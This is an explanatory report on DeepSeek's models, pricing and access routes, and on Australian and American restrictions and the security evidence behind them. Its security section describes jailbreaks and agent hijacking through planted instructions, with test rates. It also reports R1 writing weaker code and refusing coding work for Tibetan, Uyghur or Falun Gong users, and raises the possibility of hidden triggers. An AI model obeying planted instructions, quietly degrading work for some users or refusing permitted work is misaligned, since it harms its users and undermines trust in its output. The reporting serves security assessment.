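# DeepSeek: Western restrictions and its spread in developing countries, 2025–2026

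## DeepSeek and the ways people use it

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that offers a free chatbot and publishes the models behind it for anyone to download and run. Since it became famous in January 2025, governments in several rich countries, including Australia, Germany and the United States, have moved to limit its use on security and privacy grounds. Over the same period, people in many poorer countries have started using it. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, Microsoft reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek was gaining users in much of Africa and in countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, where American services face restrictions, while adoption in North America and Europe stayed low.

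People use DeepSeek in several ways, and a rule that stops one may not affect the others. For example, an order to delete the app from government phones does not affect a copy of the model on an American company's servers. This section therefore explains what the company makes and how people access it, before the report turns to the bans.

### The company and its R1 model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and its initial funding came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. A US Senate bill to prohibit federal agencies from using DeepSeek covers the app of "High Flyer or an entity owned by High Flyer", according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was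 hiring, adding computing capacity and raising funds as it tried to regain ground on its Chinese rivals.

DeepSeek became famous when it released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with problems in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. On the release page, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", then the best-known reasoning model, and said the method had needed very little labelled data.

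That claim rested on the company's own tests, so readers in January 2025 had some reason for caution. But DeepSeek's prices were public. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's list prices for o1 at the time were $15 and $60, roughly 27 times as much. DeepSeek also gave away the model itself, which OpenAI had not done with o1. Many people in the industry had assumed that Chinese companies were further behind. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the research, which Liang co-wrote, and called it a "landmark paper".

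### The models since R1

R1 is now an old model. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 series in April 2026, the finished V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. On 17 October, it released an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on its website, app and API. The company claimed that the update scored higher on benchmarks, worked faster and produced shorter outputs than the September version (DeepSeek, 2026).

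DeepSeek called its October release a minor update, according to *DeepSeek випускає оновлену модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story. The same story ranks the closed American models as the best available, though they cost considerably more.

In August 2026 *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported how a slightly older DeepSeek model scored on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. V4-Flash-0731, DeepSeek's small model of that summer, scored 50 points, level with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well ahead at 57, the highest score among models with open weights.

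If DeepSeek's own figures are right, its September and October models are better than the one in that table, but its competitors have improved too. DeepSeek now seems to be a strong and very cheap follower, a less dramatic position than the one it appeared to hold in early 2025. But a gap of a few points on a composite index may matter very little to someone choosing a free assistant on a phone.

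### Where a typed question goes

A shopkeeper in Kampala who wants to know how to calculate the import duty on a box of phone chargers could ask DeepSeek in three ways.

The simplest way to use DeepSeek is through the DeepSeek app, the company's own chatbot on phones and the web. She types the question, and the app sends it to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the model produces an answer. Chinese law governs the company, which now holds her question. Ugandan privacy law may apply as well, but a regulator in Kampala would have to enforce it against a company in Hangzhou.

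She might instead use a bookkeeping program that a local developer has built on DeepSeek's API, a paid connection through which other software sends requests to a model. The program adds its own instructions to her question and sends both to DeepSeek. This changes little about which laws apply or where the data goes, because the same Chinese company receives the text. But the developer also handles her question, and she may not know that DeepSeek is involved. A ban that only removes the app from phones would not affect this arrangement.

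The third way to use DeepSeek depends on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. DeepSeek publishes them as files, and anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting DeepSeek. The files themselves do not send anything back to the company.

Most people who use the weights go through third-party hosting, in which another company runs the model on its servers and sells or lends access. One host is the American chipmaker NVIDIA, whose page for *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* offers the model as a trial service under NVIDIA's terms, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. If the shopkeeper's bookkeeping program used this service, her question would go to NVIDIA, which is subject to American law, and DeepSeek would not see it.

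On 8 October 2026, the comparison site ModelIndex.ai listed 31 providers of the September model in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Developers with enough hardware can instead run the model on their own machines with vLLM, a free program for serving models, so users' questions need not go to an outside provider. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives instructions for this setup.

Third-party hosting addresses the worry about Chinese servers, but the model's weights still reflect its training, including whatever DeepSeek taught it to say about politics. The American federal order of 2026 also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). On its face, that wording includes products built on a DeepSeek model even if they send no data to China.

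### The licence, and what "free" means

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The model comes with no warranty. DeepSeek's release page invited people to "distill & commercialize freely". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek had already used R1 this way to make six smaller models, which it published the same day. The October 2026 weights also carry the MIT licence, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*.

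DeepSeek calls its models open source, but "open weights" is more accurate because the company does not release the training data. Users can run and modify the models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch or inspect everything that went into them.

This licence matters for restrictions mainly because it is hard to undo. Copies of R1 have been on other people's computers since January 2025, and neither DeepSeek nor a government acting against it can recall them. Users of the API, however, can lose access to a model. When V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) retired the previous Flash model and redirected requests for it to the new one. It announced that requests for V4-Pro would also be redirected, but dropped the plan before it took effect, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). A developer who had downloaded the V4 weights could have kept using them throughout.

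The DeepSeek app has no subscription fee, so people can use it without a bank card, which many in poorer countries do not have. Microsoft concluded in its report that the absence of fees had "lowered the barrier for millions of users, especially in price-sensitive regions". Users still need a phone, electricity and mobile data, and they share their questions with DeepSeek.

Developers, by contrast, must prepay to use DeepSeek's API. eesel AI's *How to use the DeepSeek V4 Flash API (with real code)* warns that requests succeed until the balance reaches zero and then fail with a payment error, possibly halfway through a job. Developers therefore need a way to send money before their first request, and for a student in Niamey that may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

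The weights are free to download, but running them can require far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. vLLM describes a compressed four-bit format for most of them, and even if all were stored that way, the files would take up about 276 gigabytes. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are more practical for a person with one computer, but they are much weaker than the current ones.

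### What the API costs

The table compares current dollar prices for V4.1-Flash, as given by Yotta Labs, with earlier DeepSeek prices and the January 2025 price of o1. The October update did not change the V4.1-Flash prices.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, January 2025 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, earlier in 2026 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
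| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Input that the servers have recently processed, such as instructions that a program repeats with each request, costs $0.003 per million tokens off-peak. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026). In Kampala that is 4:00 to 7:00 and 9:00 to 13:00, so a Ugandan developer pays the lower rate after 13:00.

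DeepSeek's cheapest output now costs more than twice the $0.28 it earlier listed for V4-Flash, although the company presented the September rates as a price cut. They may have been a cut from the rates in force that week. An exchange with 500 tokens in and 500 out still costs less than four hundredths of a cent off-peak, so five dollars would pay for about 13,000 exchanges. It would pay for fewer if the model writes long reasoning before each answer, since that counts as output.

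The low price is partly due to the model's design. V4.1-Flash is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the network consists of 384 separate blocks at each layer. For each token, a routing step picks six of these blocks to run alongside one that is always on. Only 8 billion of the model's 552 billion parameters are used for each input token, and 16 billion for each output token. DeepSeek therefore pays for the computation of a much smaller model, though it must still keep the full model in memory. Competition among hosts also pushes prices down. Morph, one provider on the ModelIndex.ai list, charged $0.023 for input and $0.424 for output, less than DeepSeek itself.

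Cost per finished task is a better guide than price per token for comparing DeepSeek with a current American rival, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. The DeepLearning.AI article compares V4-Flash-0731 with GPT-5.6 Luna on this basis. V4-Flash-0731 cost about three cents per task on the Intelligence Index, while Luna cost substantially more and scored one point higher. The three-cent figure reflects DeepSeek's summer prices, so the figure for the October model will differ somewhat.

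### Timeline of restrictions and Microsoft's findings

- 31 January 2025: Texas bars DeepSeek from state government devices.
- 4 February 2025: Australia orders federal bodies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems.
- 27 June 2025: Berlin's data protection commissioner reports the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful content.
- During 2025: Microsoft bans its own employees from using DeepSeek.
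- January 2026: Microsoft publishes its estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country.
- 24 July 2026: The US Department of Homeland Security issues an order excluding DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies.
- 20 October 2026: The department publishes that order, which leaves private computers and personal use alone, as Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reports.

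## The security and privacy evidence

Critics of DeepSeek tend to make four claims at once: that user data goes to China, where the state can demand it; that the company secures its app badly; that its models are unsafe or politically biased; and that the models could hide malicious code. The quality of the evidence varies widely. It also matters which claims are true, because some concern DeepSeek's own app and servers and others concern the models wherever they run.

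### User data and Chinese law

In the privacy policy it updated on 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) acknowledges that it will "directly collect, process and store" users' personal data in China. This includes what they type, their IP addresses and unique device identifiers. DeepSeek keeps a user's inputs for as long as the account exists and uses them to train its models. It may also share personal data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to.

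DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people who use its models through another company's software. DeepSeek makes the software's developer responsible for telling those users what happens to their data, so a shopkeeper in Kampala whose bookkeeping program runs on DeepSeek would have to look for the developer's policy.

The US House Select Committee on China cites four Chinese laws that it says compel companies to share data with the authorities. The best known is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help.

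The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Under Article 35, police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must follow a strict approval procedure, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support. The committee's fourth example, the Personal Information Protection Law, is mainly a privacy statute and supports the committee's argument much less.

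None of these provisions mentions a court, and it is hard to see how a company in Hangzhou could refuse a request, though the provisions do not give the state a standing copy of everything DeepSeek holds. American agencies can also demand data from American companies, sometimes in secret, but those companies can fight an order before an independent judge, and several publish counts of the requests they receive. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek has offered no transparency about access by Chinese authorities.

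China's foreign ministry responded to the first bans in February 2025. It said the government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That does not fully address the objection, because a request for data under the National Intelligence Law would be legal in China.

Neither the House committee nor Christakis cites a case of DeepSeek handing user data to the state. An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no evidence. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because Article 7 would forbid DeepSeek from disclosing one. It is fair to conclude that the state has the legal power to get the data, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has used that power.

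### The security of the app and the servers

The most detailed study of the app is by NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile software. Its researchers ran the iPhone version on real devices, monitored its network traffic and used two reverse-engineering tools to inspect the code as it ran. They published the results on 6 February 2025.

NowSecure found that DeepSeek's iOS app sent some registration and device data over the internet without encryption when a user first opened it. Anyone in control of the network could read or change that data. Apple's operating system normally blocks unencrypted traffic, but DeepSeek had switched off this protection for the whole app. The app also encrypted a user ID with Triple DES, an outdated cipher, using a key written into the app itself, where anyone who takes a copy apart can find it. NowSecure also recovered sensitive data from a cache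 on the phone, although an attacker would usually need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

These are basic mistakes for an app with millions of users, but NowSecure did not show that a stranger on the same network could read someone's chats. The unencrypted requests it reproduces went to addresses that register and profile the device. The addresses it lists for chats begin with "https", which means the app encrypted that traffic.

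Device data can matter even without the chats. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper. The other has the latest iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and might interest an intelligence agency much more. The researchers add that many other apps collect data in this way. They did not run the same tests on an American assistant, so their study cannot show that DeepSeek's app was worse than ChatGPT's.

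Some of the data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Krebs on Security (2025), NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting a cloud service or the two companies shared data more widely. South Korea's privacy regulator later took up the matter. DeepSeek acknowledged failures in South Korea, suspended its service there, blocked transfers to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the company behind the platform, and let users opt out of training. Christakis recounts that the service was back within ten weeks. In Europe, by contrast, DeepSeek at first replied that EU law did not apply to it.

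NowSecure's findings apply to one version of the iPhone app, and DeepSeek has had almost two years to change it. In its original post, NowSecure said only that it hoped for fixes. In a shorter notice, it said it had not analysed the Android app, which matters more in Africa because few people there own iPhones.

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a more serious problem, a database on DeepSeek's servers that anyone could open without a password. They found it within minutes while checking about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses. The database held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, which included users' chats in plain text and secret API keys. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. The researchers listed its tables but did not run more intrusive queries.

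Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz does not report whether anyone else had found it first. Companies in many countries have made this kind of mistake, and it did not depend on any involvement by the Chinese state. But it exposed users whose chats were in those logs more than anything NowSecure found in the app.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as how to make a weapon. Agent hijacking targets agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as reading and answering email. An attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

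The main government tests are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Christakis reports that the jailbreak tests used 17 well-known techniques and that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results therefore apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's servers.

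Private companies had run smaller tests early in 2025. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none (Fortune, 2025). SecurityWeek gives the other models' scores. WithSecure, a Finnish company, measured how often models obeyed planted instructions, and R1 came 17th out of 19.

| Test | DeepSeek result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: complied with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | American models: 8% |
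| CAISI: hijacked agent sent phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% |
| CAISI: hijacked agent tried to leak login details | R1-0528: 37% | GPT-5 and Opus 4: 4% on average |
| Cisco: harmful prompts that succeeded, out of 50 | R1: 100% | OpenAI o1: 26%; others: 36% to 96% |
| WithSecure: planted instructions that succeeded | R1: 77% | OpenAI o1-preview: 27% |

CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". But gaps this large are hard to explain by a tester's preferences, and a Finnish company found a similar gap using a different method.

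In Cisco's test, R1 let through all 50 prompts, but one of the other models let through 48 (96%), so the result is less damning than it sounds. Axios also reported in *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) that American models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. DeepSeek did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

A jailbreak needs a user who wants the harmful answer, so the danger is mostly to other people. Jailbreaks pose no danger to someone who asks DeepSeek about import duty. Hijacking can harm the user directly, and a 37% chance of leaking passwords in a simulated attack is a good reason for a business that wants an agent to read its email to choose another model.

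All of these models are now old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers a newer one, but only its capability and cost. It puts V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and finds it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, so the newer cost result shows that the agency does report findings that favour DeepSeek. CAISI published no jailbreak, hijacking or censorship rates for V4 Pro, and the 94% figure is for a model from May 2025.

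### Censorship in the models

Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. DeepSeek has to follow these rules in China, and they affect its models' answers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

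The absolute rates behind this ratio are fairly low. V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI later used a larger set of questions in four languages and reported the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. On that set, R1-0528 matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. Both tests used questions about subjects on which the party has an official position, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

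Some of the censorship happens outside the model, through an automatic filter in the DeepSeek app that can erase an answer. A different host would not have this filter. But CAISI saw the same patterns of censorship when it ran the weights locally, which means DeepSeek trained them into the model.

The refusals are also hard to remove. The American search company Perplexity retrained a version of R1, called R1-1776, to take the censorship out, and found none when it tested the model on its own fixed set of questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that searches for topics a model will not discuss instead of working from a list. When the researchers ran it on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, they still found a substantial number of refusals.

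### Code quality after political prompts

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for a less obvious effect of political training. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and varied one irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. They tried 121 versions of that detail, some with no political content, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. Another AI model graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

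R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added detail, a respectable result for its time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the researchers told it that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

That figure also comes from a small sample. Each version of the detail produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 versions, one or two might differ by that much by chance. The result is more convincing because the significant differences involved Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and that pattern would not be expected by chance.

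R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some refusals, R1's reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights to avoid any filter in DeepSeek's app or API, so the refusals came from the model itself.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, but the flaws were milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's site.

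CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training the model to favour the party's positions also taught it to treat certain names as bad, and that this affected the code it writes. The company says it lacks the information to confirm this, and that other models may have their own trigger words. Most users in Kampala or São Paulo may never encounter the effect, but a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation should probably not use R1 to write software.

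### Malicious code in the files

The claim that DeepSeek's models could hide malicious code can mean that the downloaded files contain a program that attacks the computer. A model's weights are only numbers, but some file formats and settings allow code to run when the model loads.

Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Protect AI did find altered versions, uploaded by other people, that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A search for R1 on the site returned more than 1,000 derivative models. HiddenLayer, another security company, pointed out that the official R1 setup involved enabling a setting that lets the download run its own Python code. This calls for caution but is not evidence of an attack. It is safer to use the official files and read any code that comes with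 them.

The other meaning is that DeepSeek could have trained a model to behave badly when a prompt contains a particular word or comes from a particular customer. A scan of the files would not catch this, because the behaviour would be encoded in billions of ordinary-looking numbers. Testers can only try many prompts and look for odd results. CrowdStrike did this and found some, but judged them accidental. Such tests cannot prove that any model, including an American one, has no hidden trigger.

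### Which risks third-party hosting removes

NowSecure urged companies to ban the iPhone app but suggested that they could use DeepSeek's models on their own servers or through a host such as Microsoft. It warned that the censorship would remain. The table shows whether each of the other risks would also remain, assuming a host outside China that does not pass prompts to DeepSeek.

| Risk | DeepSeek app | DeepSeek's API | Third-party hosting |
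|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored in China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faults found in the iPhone app in 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Leaks from DeepSeek's servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks and agent hijacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a host can add safeguards |
| Political censorship | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the app's extra filter |
| Weaker code after political prompts | Likely with R1 | Likely with R1 | Yes with R1 |
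| Tampered copies of the weights | No | No | Only if the host uses an unofficial copy |

A host can also leak data, as DeepSeek did, and its government can make demands of it.

### The House committee's report

The House committee, led by Republican chairman John Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. In it, the committee calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and accuses the company of spying, spreading propaganda, copying American models through distillation and using restricted Nvidia chips. The report's evidence of spying is much weaker than its language suggests.

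Its central charge is that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that American regulators have barred. The charge comes from an Associated Press story, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025). Feroot, a Canadian company, found code in DeepSeek's web login page that pointed to China Mobile's systems, and two academics confirmed that the code was there. None of them saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule this out for other users, and they did not examine the mobile app. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the reporter's questions.

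The House Select Committee on China concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". In the next paragraph, it states that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls. It then calls the website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The committee gives no evidence between its admission and these claims to resolve the uncertainty.

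The committee's claims have smaller problems of the same sort. It writes that DeepSeek sends "much of its data" without meaningful protection and cites a news article, but NowSecure had found that the app sent some registration and device data unencrypted. The committee also says that DeepSeek collects data on how a person types. DeepSeek had removed that item from its privacy policy two months earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. The removal does not prove that the collection stopped, but the committee does not mention it.

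The committee's best-known figure is that DeepSeek alters or suppresses 85% of its responses on politically sensitive topics. It comes from Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a test by the software company Promptfoo. Webster chose prompts that the Chinese government was likely to censor, and R1 refused 85% of them. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Avoids 85 Percent Of Prompts Related To Sensitive Topics Surrounding China* gives the total as 1,360 prompts. The test is good evidence that R1 avoids these subjects, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would notice.

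The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits that limit and presents the figure as a share of all DeepSeek's responses. It also says that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" user data to the Chinese Communist Party. The report itself says that DeepSeek admits sending data to China, and it documents no transfer to the party.

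DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on the House Select Committee's report, according to Huot-Marchand (2025) in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The article quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who objects that American models also collect users' data and that their makers do not explain how they use it. She is right about the companies, but her objection does not address state access to the data.

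The committee has good evidence that DeepSeek stores data in China, that Chinese law lets the state ask for it, and that the models censor political topics. But its evidence on spying doesn't justify the full scope of its recommendation that the federal government stop buying any AI model of Chinese origin. That would include DeepSeek models on American servers that send nothing to China. The case for excluding those has to rest on the models themselves, and the better evidence for it, from CAISI and CrowdStrike, came out months after the committee made its recommendation.

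## Australia's ban on government systems

Late on 4 February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Australia ordered its federal departments and agencies to remove the company's products from their systems. Stephanie Foster, a senior public servant and Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, issued the order, Direction 001-2025, to the heads of other government bodies. Parliament did not pass a law against DeepSeek, and Australians can still use it on their own phones.

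### How the direction works

Foster's power comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets rules for how federal bodies protect their people, information and resources. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the Secretary may issue a direction to deal with a security risk after considering advice from the government's technical authorities. The head of each body must comply.

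The framework applies to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", federal bodies that are legally part of the government and not separate corporations. That covers nearly all federal departments and agencies, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. The framework does not apply to the ABC, Australia Post or NBN Co, which runs the national broadband network.

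From 5 February, these bodies had to find and remove every DeepSeek product, application and web service on their systems and mobile devices. They also had to prevent staff from installing, using or accessing them, SpaceDaily's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025) reported. They had to report their compliance to Home Affairs, according to Packham's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* (2025).

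Blocking access matters because anyone with a browser can use DeepSeek without installing it. The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025), which followed the federal order, suggests that agencies use device-management software to find and remove the app, and internet filters to block the website.

Foster wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk". She told agencies to manage the risks from its "extensive collection of data", which could be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" at odds with Australian law. "Extrajudicial" means without a court, which fairly describes the Chinese laws on access to data. This concern applies to anything that sends text to DeepSeek's servers, but much less to a copy of the model that sends nothing to China.

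A government body can seek an exemption only for national security or regulatory work, including law enforcement. An agency investigating DeepSeek, for example, might need to open the app. The rule is stricter than the one for TikTok, which an agency's own chief security officer can approve for any "legitimate business reason", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

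### What the direction leaves alone

The direction bars officials at departments such as Treasury from using DeepSeek on work laptops, but they can use it on their own phones if the phones are not connected to a government network. It does not apply to Australia Post's work computers, though Australia Post could make its own rule. On the morning after the direction was issued, DeepSeek was still the most popular free app in Apple's Australian store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*.

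The government also decided not to extend the ban to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power, telecoms, finance and transport, although the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act would have let it do so. Packham reports that officials briefed these companies the next day and gave them "strong encouragement" to adopt the same ban themselves.

### A DeepSeek model on an Australian server

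Home Affairs' public summary of the direction repeats the phrase "products, applications and web services" without defining it, so the summary doesn't make clear whether a department could download the weights of R1 and run them on its own computer. No data would go to DeepSeek, but the model would still be a DeepSeek product in the ordinary sense of the word.

The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* is the best guide to what the ban covers. Its definition includes everything "supplied directly or indirectly by DeepSeek" or its related companies, but excludes open-source language models if the entire codebase is available for inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and "appropriate mitigations" are in place.

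The South Australian Government (2025) uses the same definition word for word in its ruling. Much of the rest of that ruling matches the passages of the federal direction quoted in news reports. Two states are unlikely to have written the same exception independently, so it probably came from the federal government. If so, a federal department can run R1 on its own machines.

The condition about the codebase is best read as requiring only published weights and the code to run them. DeepSeek does not release its training data, so a stricter reading that required it would exclude DeepSeek's own models. An exception for open-source models in a rule about DeepSeek would then have little purpose.

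The exception less clearly covers a model on a commercial server. If an Australian cloud company hosts R1 and a public servant uses it through a website, the model is not on a government system. DeepSeek has arguably supplied it "indirectly", so the Victorian wording seems to prohibit this use even if the data never leaves Australia. Private companies can still use the same service.

In Scimex's *Australian federal government bans Chinese AI DeepSeek on devices* (2025), Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist at the University of Adelaide, said that some governments had banned the app but not the model. He added that people would already have found any unethical code in it, which is reassuring about the software but not about the weights.

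### The states and territories

The first Australian restriction came at the end of January 2025, when the New South Wales Department of Customer Service blocked DeepSeek on its own systems. The department described this as its usual approach to many new applications. The other states and territories acted after the federal order. The table draws on their documents and on iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*.

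| State or territory | Date in 2025 | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Late January | One department restricted access before the federal order |
| South Australia | 5 February | Exempts open models on government systems; tells staff not to use DeepSeek for government work |
| Australian Capital Territory | 10 February | Covers all government devices |
| Tasmania | 11 February | Premier's direction to heads of agencies, with immediate effect |
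| Western Australia | February | Agencies had to report compliance by 19 February |
| Northern Territory | February | Covers government systems and mobile devices |
| Queensland | February | Moved in April to a general list of restricted products |
| Victoria | Announced in February | Exempts open models on government systems; agencies may depart from the rule with written reasons |

Tasmania had told iTnews that it was still considering its position. On 11 February, its Premier issued a direction under the state's own protective security framework, on the advice of intelligence and security agencies. The head of the state's public service assured all staff in a message, *Banning DeepSeek*, that the order was "no cause for concern" (Morgan-Wicks, 2025).

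Victoria's guideline is less strict than the federal rule. Agencies must remove DeepSeek and prevent its installation, but they are only encouraged to use technical controls to block its use. An agency that wants to depart from the guideline must explain why in writing to the head of the Department of Premier and Cabinet.

Victoria also gives the most specific rules for using DeepSeek safely under an exemption. Staff must use a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address and enter only public information. They must delete the product when they no longer need it. These precautions would considerably limit what DeepSeek could learn about the user or the agency.

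Personal devices that public servants use for work are a gap in any ban of this kind. In South Australia, agencies that allow these devices must formally assess the risk of DeepSeek. Queensland only recommends that the devices' owners avoid DeepSeek.

The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) states that the order does not cover other AI products. Western Australian public servants could therefore keep using ChatGPT, subject to the state's general AI policy.

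### Huawei, TikTok and Kaspersky

Australian ministers had already used the phrase "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" in August 2018, when they warned telecoms companies that equipment makers subject to such directions could put 5G networks at risk. The decision kept the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of Australia's 5G networks, although ministers did not name any company. It went further than the DeepSeek direction in one respect, because it limited what private phone companies could buy.

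The TikTok direction of April 2023 is a closer precedent. It used the same framework and also did not cover personal devices, and several politicians joined TikTok before the 2025 election. But Home Affairs describes it as restricting one application on government devices. The DeepSeek direction covers all the company's products, including its web services, and applies to government systems as well as devices.

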